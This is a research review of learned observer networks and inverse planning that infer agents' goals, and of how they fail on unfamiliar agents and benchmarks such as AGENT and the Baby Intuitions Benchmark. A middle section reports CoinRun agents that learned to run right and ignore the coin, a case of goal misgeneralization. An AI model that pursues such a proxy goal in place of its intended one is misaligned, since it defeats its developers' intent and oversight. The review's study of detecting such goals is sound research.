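Keeping only the best 20 of 33 networks removed the weakest 39% from both sets. This somewhat resembles normal practice, since developers rarely deploy their worst training runs. It also removed many of the agents most likely to wander, get stuck or pursue their object inconsistently, and those agents' goals would be harder to infer.

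The held-out agents had new weights, and some had new habits, but they shared their designs, training method and reward scheme with the agents ToMnet had trained on. Each also preferred one of the same four objects, so ToMnet only had to infer which of the four a new agent preferred. The training and held-out sets both included all three species of trained agent and all four preferences, so Mao and colleagues misread the experiment when they write that ToMnet generalises well to a species of agent it has never seen.

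## Agents and goals outside the training population

Outside such tests, an observer may encounter agents with goals that no training agent had, or a population in which a goal that was rare in training is common.

### Four kinds of novelty

The smallest departure from the training population is an agent with new weights and a familiar goal. ToMnet's 120 held-out agents and the "unknown" teammates in the ToMCAT cooking experiments were of this kind.

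A new population can also contain familiar goals in different proportions. Suppose agents that prefer pink make up a quarter of the training population but nine tenths of the agents that the observer meets later. The observer then starts with the wrong prior, even though it saw every goal in training. In the closest published test, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on one species of random agents and tested it on another, but those agents had habits rather than goals.

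Some agents pursue a familiar goal in a new way, perhaps because they learned by a different method or hold an unusual belief. ToMnet handled one such case by predicting how agents would respond to swaps, which were absent from its training. Doering and colleagues tested their observer on unfamiliar beliefs by holding out two of their ten belief configurations, which specify the destinations a pedestrian believes are closed. In *GRAML*, Shamir and Mirsky (2025) built a goal recogniser and tested it on agents whose learning algorithm differed from that of the agents in its training.

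An agent may have a goal that was absent from training. Many observers cannot report such a goal. Doering and colleagues state that their model does not learn goals outside its 24 destinations, and the network built by Ni and colleagues gives probabilities only for intentions on a predefined list. ToMnet is also limited by its input, which has one grid per known object and would have none for a new kind of object. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not test it on agents with new goals. Shamir and Mirsky tested their recogniser on new goals, but first gave it an example of how an agent pursues each one.

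### When the mixture changes

In the cross-species test, ToMnet predicted an agent's action probabilities from one past action. Its error was higher when the agent belonged to a different species from the one ToMnet had trained on. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared these errors with those of exact Bayesian inference using the training species as its prior.

The table shows the exact prediction errors after one observation for the two species described earlier, the repetitive one (α = 0.01) and the varied one (α = 3). Each error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between an agent's true action probabilities and the predicted ones.

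| Species assumed by the observer | Tested on repetitive agents | Tested on varied agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetitive | 0.15 | 2.02 |
| Varied | 1.33 | 0.12 |

After seeing an action once, an observer that expects repetitive agents predicts it will be repeated with probability 0.96. The correct probability for a varied agent is 0.25, so the observer's average log loss on such an agent's next action is 3.50, more than twice the 1.61 it would get by giving all five actions the same probability. An observer that expects varied agents has a smaller loss on repetitive ones, 1.40, which is slightly better than assigning equal probabilities.

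Exact inference recovers from either mistake. The prior for the repetitive species has the weight of only 0.05 observations in total, so it hardly matters after twenty real observations. A network trained on that species may not recover, because its training includes almost none of the histories that should change its predictions. About one in fifty varied agents takes five different actions in its first five observations, compared with about nine in a billion repetitive agents. ToMnet trained on 640,000 examples in this experiment, so its training data almost certainly included no such history. Given one, the Bayesian formula correctly assigns each action a probability of 0.2, but the network has to extrapolate.

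### Rare and missing goals

The corridor example shows how the same problem affects goals. Suppose the corridor is longer, a goal with a prior probability of 0.001 lies at the left end, and every other goal lies to the right. As before, each step to the left multiplies the odds of the goal on the left by e². Exact inference gives it a probability of 0.7% after one step, 5% after two, 29% after three and 75% after four. If the prior is zero, the probability stays at zero however far the agent walks.

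A network may do worse than this even when the goal is rare but not missing. One reason is that the training sample may not include any agents with the goal. If one agent in a thousand has it, a training set of 120 independently chosen agents has an 89% chance of containing none. The goal's prior in the training set is then zero instead of its real-world value of 0.001.

Even if the training set contains the goal, the goal has little influence on the loss. Suppose every training example shows four steps in this corridor and the network has to predict the fifth. Only 0.08% of the examples would show four steps to the left, and three quarters of those would come from agents with the rare goal. The correct probability of another step left is 0.69. A network that had never learned about the rare goal might predict 0.12, as if the agent had slipped four times, but this would raise its average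 loss by only 0.0007. That is far smaller than the differences between ToMnet's losses on its training and held-out agents. A large network might still learn the goal eventually, since a thousandth of ToMnet's usual 32 million examples is 32,000, but the average loss wouldn't show whether it had.

### Why an unfamiliar agent can produce a confident error

Minimising log loss brings a network's predictions close to the Bayesian ones on histories that occur in training. It does not directly constrain predictions for other histories, which depend on how the learned function extends beyond the data. For any history, ToMnet's action head produces five probabilities that sum to 1, none of which indicates that the agent is unfamiliar.

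Statisticians have studied this problem in amortized Bayesian inference, where a network trained on simulated data estimates the parameters behind real data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the real data differ from the simulations. In one experiment, the network estimated five parameters of a model of how people make quick two-way choices. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the simulated reaction times with fast guesses, slow responses caused by mind wandering, or both.

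The network's posteriors were compared with those from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slower method that does a separate calculation for every data set. Both methods used the same model of choice, which made no allowance for guessing or mind wandering, so any disagreement came from the network and not from the model's assumptions. The table shows the median distance between the two posteriors.

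| Reaction times | Distance from the MCMC posterior |
| --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.25 |
| 10% slow responses | 0.55 |
| 10% fast and slow | 1.90 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 |

*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) explains why this error differs from having the wrong model. If MCMC converges, it gives the correct posterior for the assumed model, even when that model describes reality poorly. A network's output can deviate so far from that posterior that it no longer matches any coherent Bayesian update.

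Inverse planning is like MCMC in this respect. If it wrongly favours object A because the agent's actual goal, object C, is not on its list, a reader can see that A explained the agent's steps better than any other listed goal. A learned observer could make the same mistake or an unrelated one, and a reader could not tell which from its probabilities.

Another experiment by Schmitt and colleagues is closer to the case of a goal missing from training. They trained a network to infer the style of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, such as their slant and thickness, and then gave it digits from 5 to 9. Its typical error rose from 0.11 to between 0.75 and 0.99, depending on the digit. They also warn that posteriors from a mismatched model can look legitimate, so checks based on the posterior alone are unreliable. An observer's high confidence in a goal is therefore poor evidence that the agent resembles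 the ones the observer trained on.

### Whether surprise reveals an unfamiliar goal

An obvious safeguard is to measure how surprising the agent's actions are, using the action loss at each step.

In the original nine-square corridor, this works only after the agent reaches its goal. Suppose the agent wants to stay near the unlisted object C in square 3. Its first two steps to the left have surprises of 0.69 and 0.24, the same as for an agent that wanted A. If it then steps back and forth around square 3, its average surprise rises to 1.13 per step. An agent heading for A, even one that sometimes slips, would average about 0.37, so a few steps back and forth would be suspicious.

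High surprise can also come from a familiar agent that behaves erratically. A threshold low enough to catch an unfamiliar goal might therefore flag many ordinary agents too.

Schmitt and colleagues detect unfamiliar data by checking the network's summary of it, which in ToMnet would be the character embedding. They add a term to the training loss that makes the summaries of simulated training data follow a standard normal distribution. They then measure how far the summaries of new data are from the training summaries, and flag a mismatch if the distance is greater than chance would produce 5% of the time. The test needs no examples of mismatched data. On unfamiliar digits, the distance rose from 0.02 to between 3.5 and 5.7.

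The test is less reliable with little data. In an experiment with a model of the COVID-19 epidemic, it detected three kinds of mismatch from a single time series in 99.8%, 79% and 63% of cases. With five series, it detected nearly all of them. An observer usually has to judge one agent at a time, so the test would be less reliable there, as it is with a single series, though the observer could pool evidence across agents from the same source.

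The result also depends on what information the summary keeps. Schmitt and colleagues trained one network to estimate two averages using a summary of only two numbers. It missed changes in the noise of the data, but those changes hardly affected its estimates. With four numbers it detected the changes, but its estimates got worse. An observer's embedding could similarly leave out the evidence of a new goal. If no training agent ever lingered in an empty corner, recording lingering would not have improved the character net's predictions during training. An agent that did linger might therefore get an ordinary embedding, and the test would not detect that the observer had failed to identify its goal.

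Other researchers try to make the inference itself more robust. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) divides existing methods into those that remove the mismatched features from the summary, those that replace the likelihood with a more tolerant measure of fit, and those that model the error explicitly. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) takes the second approach and proves that outliers can have only a limited effect. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) learns a model of the mismatch from the real data, but acknowledges that all such methods depend on assumptions about the kind of mismatch.

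Methods that treat observations as outliers when they don't fit the predicted goal suit an observer whose recordings contain errors, but they could backfire when the agent has a new goal. Suppose the observer predicts that the agent's goal is A, but the agent stops at C. The observations that don't fit A are the only evidence that the agent has a different goal, so a method that treats them as outliers would become more confident in A.

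### An agent that ran past the coin

In practice, unfamiliar goals can arise by accident in training, and an observer's designers may not think to include them. Langosco and colleagues produced a well-known example with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training.

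When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They then made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was trying to reach the wall. It ran straight through in all 114 cases, so "move right" describes its goal better than "reach the wall". Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it.

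A ToMnet-like observer trained on recordings from the original levels could predict perfectly without distinguishing the two goals, because every successful episode ends at both the coin and the right-hand end. Its consumption head would learn that successful agents always take the coin. If the coin then moved, the head might well keep predicting the coin with high confidence. Like the agent, the observer would have learned a pattern that held only in training.

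ToMnet's heads also differ in whether they could represent the right answer. The consumption head could give the coin a low probability, but it has no output for the end of a level. The action head could predict each move to the right without indicating where the agent was going. The successor representation could put most of its weight on the right-hand end, which is the closest ToMnet comes to describing this goal. Even this prediction would fail for the permeable wall if the map stopped at the wall. The observer must also have learned when to use a suitable output.

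Some accidental goals are easier to express. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to open chests with keys in levels with plentiful chests. When keys were plentiful instead, the agent detoured to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half. A consumption head with an output for each key could predict this behavior.

Inverse planning also fails to recognize other goals if its list contains only the coin, but someone who suspects another goal can add it without retraining anything. Langosco and colleagues did something similar in a small grid, treating every accessible square as a possible goal. They compared how well an agent's path was explained by pursuit of one of these goals and by a fixed rule with no goal. They put the probability of being goal-directed at 99.99% for an agent that went to the old location of a moved goal, and at 7% for one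 that got stuck when its starting point changed.

A list of every square as a possible goal covers any goal of reaching a place. It might also be practical in ToMnet's 121-square mazes, where planning for every square would take about a minute and a half per maze at the speed of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer in the taxi problem. But the list doesn't include the goal "collect as many keys as possible". Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

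### Predicting goals from an agent's training

An observer that knew how an agent was trained could also narrow down its likely goals before seeing it act. Brown and Young studied how far this is possible. Besides the 108 agents described earlier, they trained 190 more in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward. Some agents learned to reach one kind of object, while others had a second stage of training with a different kind.

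The agents' preferences depended more on shape than on colour. Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second, even when the second stage did not reward them. When the objects rewarded in the two stages shared a feature, such as a cross shape, the agent came to value that feature more and the second object's new feature less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young reproduced these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It describes an object by a list of features φ, with a 1 for each colour or shape it has, and an agent by ten numbers w. The object's value to the agent is

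v = φ · Sw

The matrix S sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much learning about one feature affects another. If an object is the only one in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is e^v / (1 + e^v). Training on a goal object raises its value towards a target of 1/τ. If training continues until the value gets there, and there is no distractor, the new numbers are

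w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

In words, the method works out how far the object's value falls short of the target and divides the shortfall among the object's features.

Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, they don't affect one another, and the target value for a rewarded object is 4. Training an agent on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, the object starts with a value of 2 from its shape. The remaining 2 is split equally, so cross rises to 3 and black to 1, while red stays at 2. Given a red ring and a black ring, the agent should reach the red one first about 2.7 times as often as the black one, even though its most recent training rewarded a black object. An observer given information about only the second stage would probably predict the opposite.

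The full method uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. It predicted the agents' choices better than versions that ignored the first stage of training or prevented features from affecting one another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

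This is good evidence that accidental goals can follow a pattern, at least in simple mazes. An observer could use this to give plausible unintended goals a prior above zero. But the method covers only preferences among objects with known colours and shapes, so it could not have predicted that the CoinRun agent would run right. All of the agents used the same type of network and the same learning algorithm, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. They did not combine the method with an observer, which would need to know the agent's training history to use it.

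### Broader training, abstention and new examples

The most direct remedy is to train the observer on a wider population, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did when they mixed the repetitive and varied species. This raises an ideal observer's loss only slightly. By the ln(1/p) bound, mixing two equally common species adds at most ln 2, or 0.69, to the observer's total loss on any one agent.

A broader training population can include agents with accidental goals without anyone listing those goals. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random. An observer trained on recordings of such agents in levels with moved coins would see some pursue the coin and others run to the end. This would help only with goals that the chosen training methods produce.

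As a second remedy, the observer could abstain from naming a goal when an agent's embedding is unusual, or pass the case to a slower method. Schmitt and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for statistical inference, using their test to pick out doubtful data sets for separate treatment. Their results make this approach promising for large mismatches, but they come from statistical models rather than from observers of agents. Abstaining also would not identify the agent's goal.

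Shamir and Mirsky's recogniser, GRAML, can learn a new goal from a single example. They first train agents on a set of base goals and record their behaviour. A recurrent network turns each recording into a vector, and training brings two vectors together if the agents had the same goal and pushes them apart if they did not. The similarity of two vectors, v and u, is

similarity = exp(−Σᵢ |vᵢ − uᵢ|)

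GRAML's network converts a recording of an agent's behaviour into a vector. The similarity between two vectors is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. A user can add a goal without changing the network's weights by supplying a recording of an agent reaching it. GRAML then assigns each new agent to the goal whose recording is most similar to the agent's behaviour so far.

The tests covered six environments, with three to nine possible goals at a time and five on average. In the two grid environments and the two point-mass mazes, the comparison method trained a separate policy for every new goal. In the parking and robot-arm tasks, it used one policy trained on many goals. The table shows the proportion of goals each method identified correctly.

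| Environment | GRAML, first half of the path | Comparison, first half | GRAML, whole path | Comparison, whole path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid mazes | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Point-mass mazes | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Parking | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Robot arm | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

GRAML was usually somewhat less accurate than training a policy for each new goal, but much faster to adapt. With an example from an expert, it needed no adaptation time. When it had to generate its own examples, it took 36 seconds for the parking task and 87 seconds for the robot arm. The comparison methods all exceeded a two-hour limit, and one that trained a policy for each of five parking goals took ten hours.

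GRAML's ability to handle new goals still depends on its training. Its accuracy in the parking task improved with more base goals, and Shamir and Mirsky warn that it may fail to recognise goals in parts of an environment that training did not cover. The new goals in these tests were also similar in kind to the old ones, such as different places to reach. The results don't show that GRAML, if trained only on agents that travel to places, could learn to recognise when an agent's goal is to collect keys.

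GRAML also always returns a goal from its current list, even if none is a good match. For example, it would return a goal with a similarity of 0.05 if the next best had 0.02. A minimum similarity would let it return no goal, but Shamir and Mirsky did not test one. For the CoinRun agent, someone would first have to notice that it was running past the coin. One recording of this might then be enough for GRAML to recognise other agents that do the same.

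No published observer network appears to have been trained or tested on agents known to have misgeneralized goals. The agents for such an experiment already exist. Brown and Young measured the preferences of all 298 of their agents and released their code and data, so researchers could train an observer on agents with some of the training histories and test it on agents whose preferences came from other histories.

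## Tests of learned observers against inverse planning in unfamiliar situations

Rabinowitz and colleagues drew ToMnet's training and test mazes from the same distribution, so their results are weak evidence of how it would perform in new kinds of situations. In 2021, two research groups published benchmarks, AGENT and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, in which the situation changes between training and testing. Researchers have tested both learned observers and inverse planners on each.

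### Scoring surprise

Both benchmarks use violation of expectation, a design from research on infants. Infants watch an agent behave consistently several times, then see an ending that either fits the pattern or breaks it. They tend to look longer at endings they did not expect. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants repeatedly saw a hand reach left for a ball, ignoring a bear on the right. After the toys changed places, infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though the leftward movement was familiar. They seem to have understood that the goal of the reach was the ball and not the left side.

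The earlier scenes serve as the model's familiarization episodes. The model then assigns a surprise score to each of two versions of a test episode, one plausible and one implausible. The score usually measures how far the agent's behavior differs from the model's prediction. The model gets the pair right if the implausible version scores higher, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. Both benchmarks provide only plausible endings for training.

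The implausible ending often looks more like the familiarization episodes than the plausible one does, as in Woodward's experiment. A model that relies on superficial similarity will therefore tend to have an accuracy below 50%. Accuracy depends only on which ending gets the higher score, so a model gets full credit for a pair even if its two scores are almost identical.

### AGENT and its two models

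*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) contains 3,360 trials covering four scenarios. The trials use 3D animations of a simple shape moving towards objects past walls, ramps, platforms and gaps.

In the goal preferences scenario, an agent goes to one of two objects, and the implausible ending shows it going to the other. In the action efficiency scenario, an agent first gets past an obstacle by the best available route. The obstacle then disappears, shrinks, moves aside or gains a door, and in most implausible endings the agent repeats its detour. In the unobserved constraints scenario, a screen hides the middle of the agent's path. The agent visibly jumps or swerves, and the screen then falls to reveal either an obstacle that explains the movement or nothing that would. In the cost–reward scenario, the agent crosses a medium-sized obstacle to get one object but only an easy obstacle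 to get another. Both objects then appear together for the first time, and the implausible ending shows the agent choosing the one it had made less effort to reach.

The researchers adapted ToMnet to these scenes as ToMnet-G. It replaces ToMnet's grids with a graph neural network, which represents each thing in the scene as a node and passes information between nodes. Each node records the thing's position, size and colour, and whether it is an agent, an object or an obstacle. Like ToMnet, ToMnet-G summarises the familiarization videos in a character embedding. It then predicts the agent's whole path in the test scene. The surprise score measures how far the actual path departs from the predicted one.

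Their other model, BIPaCK (short for Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), rebuilds each scene in a physics simulator, using blocks for obstacles and spheres for everything else. Each of its hypotheses h specifies physical settings such as gravity and friction, the reward of each object to the agent, and the cost of moving. For each hypothesis, a planner finds the path Γ̂ₕ with the best balance of reward and cost. BIPaCK then compares this with the observed path Γ:

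P(Γ | h) ∝ exp(−β D(Γ, Γ̂ₕ))

Here D is the distance between the two paths and β is 0.2, so a path that is 5 units further from the plan is 37% as likely. The formula resembles the Boltzmann likelihood but applies to a whole path rather than to each action. BIPaCK first weights the hypotheses by how well they explain the training videos, then adjusts the weights after the familiarization videos. Its surprise score is the average distance between the test path and the planned paths, so the two models measure surprise similarly.

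### What happened when trials were new

Shu and colleagues first tested the models after training them on every type of trial, then ran four tests of generalization. In one, they trained the models on a single scenario but held out one type of trial, such as those with a smaller obstacle. In another, they held out an entire scenario. The other two tests gave the models less to learn from. The models either trained on one type of trial and were tested on the other types in its scenario, or trained on one scenario and were tested on the other three. BIPaCK's accuracy generally changed little even in these two tests, while ToMnet-G did well on only a few combinations of training and test trials. Shu and colleagues also asked 300 people to rate how surprising the endings were. The table shows the proportion of pairs ordered correctly when the models had seen every type, when one type was held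 out, and when one scenario was held out.

| Scenario | People | ToMnet-G, all seen | BIPaCK, all seen | ToMnet-G, type held out | BIPaCK, type held out | ToMnet-G, scenario held out | BIPaCK, scenario held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal preferences | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Action efficiency | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
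| Unobserved constraints | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Cost–reward | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

When training covered every type of trial, ToMnet-G did about as well as a single human viewer, though the average rating from ten viewers put every pair in the right order. On new types of trial or new scenarios, ToMnet-G's score fell by 19 to 25 points, while BIPaCK's fell by 2.

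Even the score of 0.90 overstates what ToMnet-G had learned. The goal preferences scenario has four types of trial. In two of them, the agent's preferred object is also easier to reach at test, because the other object is behind a harder obstacle. ToMnet-G got every one of these pairs right. In the other two types, both objects take equal effort to reach, and only the familiarization video shows which one the agent prefers. ToMnet-G's accuracy on these was 0.57 and 0.67, while people scored at least 0.92 on all four types. Shu and colleagues concluded that ToMnet-G had learned to predict that agents avoid the harder obstacle, without inferring what they prefer.

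The same shortcut fits the results for the cost–reward scenario when that scenario was excluded from training. ToMnet-G scored 0.95 when the less preferred object was harder to reach and 0.55 when the effort was equal.

ToMnet-G did worst on efficiency trials in which the implausible ending showed the agent passing straight through a solid wall. When this type was held out of training, the network got only 5% of the pairs right. In the other efficiency trials, the plausible path was usually the more direct one, so the network had probably learned to expect direct paths without learning that walls block them. A version trained on the other three scenarios scored 85% on the same trials, which suggests that the network could learn about walls from suitable examples.

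BIPaCK was least accurate on trials with a smaller wall, where its score fell from 0.85 to 0.75 when it was trained without the efficiency scenario. It overestimated the effort of jumping, so it predicted that agents would walk around the wall.

### Recombining what training taught

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) made all the test tasks in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* different from the training tasks. The videos show simple shapes in a grid world, viewed from above. Each episode has eight familiarization trials and a test trial.

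The 28,000 training episodes cover four tasks. In the first, an agent travels to the only object in the maze. In the second, two objects are right beside the agent, and it repeatedly chooses the same one. In the third, one object is beside the agent, and a new agent takes over partway through the episode. In the fourth, a green barrier shuts the agent in, and it has to put a key in a lock to remove the barrier before going to an object.

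The tests combine these elements. The preference test places two objects at a distance, so a model has to combine what it learned about routes from the first task with what it learned about choices from the second. In the multi-agent test, a new agent takes the object that the first agent had always passed over, which should be less surprising than the first agent taking it. The inaccessible-goal test is similar, but walls sometimes surround the preferred object, giving the agent a reason to take the other one. The efficiency test compares direct routes with detours and includes irrational agents that took pointless detours during familiarization. In the instrumental-action test, the green barrier may surround the object, stand where it blocks nothing, or be absent, and the agent should fetch the key only if the barrier is in its way.

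Gandhi and colleagues tested three learned observers modelled on ToMnet. BC-MLP and BC-RNN predict the agent's next action from video frames and past actions. Of these two, only BC-RNN uses a running memory to process the familiarization trials. Video-RNN also has a running memory, but it sees only video and predicts the next frame. For all three, the surprise score was the largest prediction error at any step of the test trial.

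### Nearer objects and familiar places

All three observers learned the training tasks, but on the preference test BC-MLP scored 26.3%, BC-RNN 48.3% and Video-RNN 47.6%.

The two observers with a running memory predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object in about 70% of trials. Their accuracy was roughly at chance because the nearer object was not reliably the preferred one. No training task had included a choice between a near object and a far one, so nothing in training would have corrected this tendency. Gandhi and colleagues suggest another possible cause. In the training episodes about preferences, the objects were so close that each trial lasted only a few steps, so the networks may not have learned to summarise longer trials.

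BC-MLP learned to predict the agent's goal as a location rather than an object. During familiarization, the preferred object stayed in roughly the same part of the maze, so the agent could have been seeking either the object or the location. The objects then swapped places. In the implausible ending, the agent went to the familiar location and took the non-preferred object, as an observer that had learned the location would predict. BC-MLP therefore got about three quarters of the pairs wrong. The researchers found this surprising because the training episodes had shown agents going to a preferred object in different places.

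The observers did better on efficiency, scoring between 93% and nearly 100% on pairs that compared an efficient route with an inefficient one. But when they had to distinguish an irrational agent's detour from a rational agent's, BC-MLP scored 73.8%, BC-RNN 56.5% and Video-RNN 50.1%. The training episodes contained no inefficient agents, so even a perfect Bayesian observer with that training population as its prior would still expect efficient routes. These low scores therefore reflect the choice of training agents at least as much as the quality of the networks.

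The benchmark's correct answers are also partly a matter of convention. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested 11-month-old infants on a selection of the same videos. The infants looked longer when an agent switched to another object and when a previously efficient agent took a detour, but showed no reliable difference in looking time on the multi-agent and inaccessible-goal tasks. For an observer of artificial agents, the right answer depends on the population. If all the agents in a population had the same favourite object, one agent's choices would be good evidence about the next agent's, but the multi-agent test rewards the opposite assumption.

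### A Bayesian model that learns about each agent

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) uses inverse planning with a Boltzmann likelihood and adds priors over traits that an agent keeps from one trial to the next. Each agent has its own probability of choosing each object and efficiency, which is the rationality parameter β.

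The prior over preferences is a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1 for every object. If an agent has chosen a red object over a blue one in n of N trials, the probability that it will choose red next is

(1 + n) / (2 + N)

This is the same kind of formula that gave the exact answer for ToMnet's random agents. The probability of red starts at 0.5, rises to 0.67 after one red choice and reaches 0.9 after eight. It resets to 0.5 for each new agent, as the multi-agent test requires. If walls surround the red object, the model removes it from the list and rescales the remaining probabilities, so blue's probability becomes 1.

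The prior over efficiency covers five values of β, from 0.2 to 0.8. Repeated detours make the low values more probable, which makes further detours less surprising. The designers built this expectation into the model, whereas the learned observers had no examples to learn it from. The designers also made every goal an object, so the model cannot wrongly infer that a location is the goal, as BC-MLP did.

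The model judges a test trial on three measures: how much the trial changes its probabilities for the agent's goal, how much the trial changes its probabilities for the agent's efficiency, and how poorly the model explains the agent's movements. After the agent has chosen red eight times, the goal probabilities change by about 0.1 if it chooses red again and by about 0.9 if it chooses blue. The model converts each measure to a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three, so a large value on any one measure is enough to make the trial implausible.

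Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model scored 99.7% on the preference test and at least 94.9% on every other test. It was slightly less accurate than Video-RNN at spotting inefficient routes. This may be because it converts the agents' continuous movement into steps on a grid, which the researchers acknowledge loses precision.

### Later learned observers

Learned observers have improved unevenly since 2021. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a transformer on the videos alone. The model predicts the agent's next position and the next frame. To limit computation, it uses only the three patches of each frame that changed most since the previous one.

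Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, instead used the files that accompany the videos and describe the contents of each maze. Their observer, IRENE, turns each frame into a graph whose nodes record each thing's type, position, colour and shape, and whose links record spatial relations such as adjacency. A transformer summarises each of the eight familiarization trials, and IRENE uses the average of these summaries to predict the agent's next position.

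The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right. All the learned observers' surprise scores use the largest error in the trial.

| Test | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN | Video transformer | IRENE | Hierarchical Bayesian model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
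| Efficiency: same path as before | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficiency: equal travel time | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental: barrier blocks nothing | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
| Instrumental: barrier blocks object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

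The video transformer scored 80.8% on preferences, so a network can learn much of this skill from the training tasks without a description of the objects. Hein and Diepold removed patches one at a time to see which affected its predictions most. In 52.6% of cases, the most influential patch came from the last two frames of a familiarization trial, when the agent normally reaches its object, so the transformer seems to have used relevant evidence.

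The transformer got some of its other answers right for poor reasons. In the instrumental-action test, it at least partly predicted in 47% of cases that the agent's first step would land on the key, although the key was usually far away. In training, the key had always been next to the agent. The transformer also often predicted that the green barrier would vanish by the end of a trial even if the agent had not used the key, because the barrier had always vanished by then in training. In the multi-agent test, its predicted frames sometimes showed the familiar agent when the video contained a new one.

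IRENE scored highest of any learned observer on the multi-agent and inaccessible-goal tests and had the highest average on efficiency. But it scored at chance on preferences, even though its input included the colour and shape of every object.

Bortoletto and colleagues interpret IRENE's multi-agent score of 74.9% as evidence that it associates preferences with particular agents. There is reason to doubt this, because another version of IRENE scored 98.2% on the same test while performing at chance on preferences. That version's graphs linked only adjacent things, which often left the agent with no links at all, and it scored 31.7% on a route test that every other observer did well on. Its multi-agent score probably came from some other difference between the two endings, such as the agent's appearance, and part of IRENE's score may have too.

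### Which training tasks helped

Bortoletto and colleagues also retrained IRENE on every smaller combination of the four training tasks. Leaving tasks out usually lowered its scores, sometimes by 40 points, so IRENE benefited from training on the tasks together. But its preference score stayed within about two points of the original 48.5% in every combination, including those with the training task about preferences.

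The multi-agent score was above chance only if training included both the preference task and the task with several agents, as one would expect if IRENE were combining the two. However, adding the green-barrier task to those two brought the score back to chance, unless training also included the single-object task. The skill is therefore not dependable, since adding a different kind of training data can remove it.

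Training on the green-barrier task made some predictions worse. Without that training, IRENE's score on trials where the barrier blocks nothing rose from 52.4% to 92.7%. When IRENE trained only on the single-object task, which has no keys or green barriers, its average on the instrumental-action test rose from 71.5% to 87.3%. An observer that has never been trained on keys can predict that the agent will go straight to the object, which is correct in two of the three kinds of trial. IRENE had learned from the barrier task that agents fetch keys, but apparently not that they do so only when the barrier is in the way.

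Bortoletto and colleagues also wanted to test IRENE on AGENT, but AGENT's creators had not released code for the benchmark or its models, and attempts to recreate them failed. As of 2024, Bortoletto and colleagues knew of no other paper that had tested a model on AGENT, so the comparison between ToMnet-G and BIPaCK still depends on the original study.

Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin make a broader criticism of learned observers in their evaluation of ToMnet-N, published in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*. They generated more varied mazes so that the network could not rely on memorised layouts. ToMnet-N predicted paths accurately and passed a test modelled on Sally–Anne, but Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin attribute this mainly to pattern recognition, noting that about 10% of the training data showed false-belief scenarios. They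 conclude that machine theory of mind may need a different approach from meta-learning.

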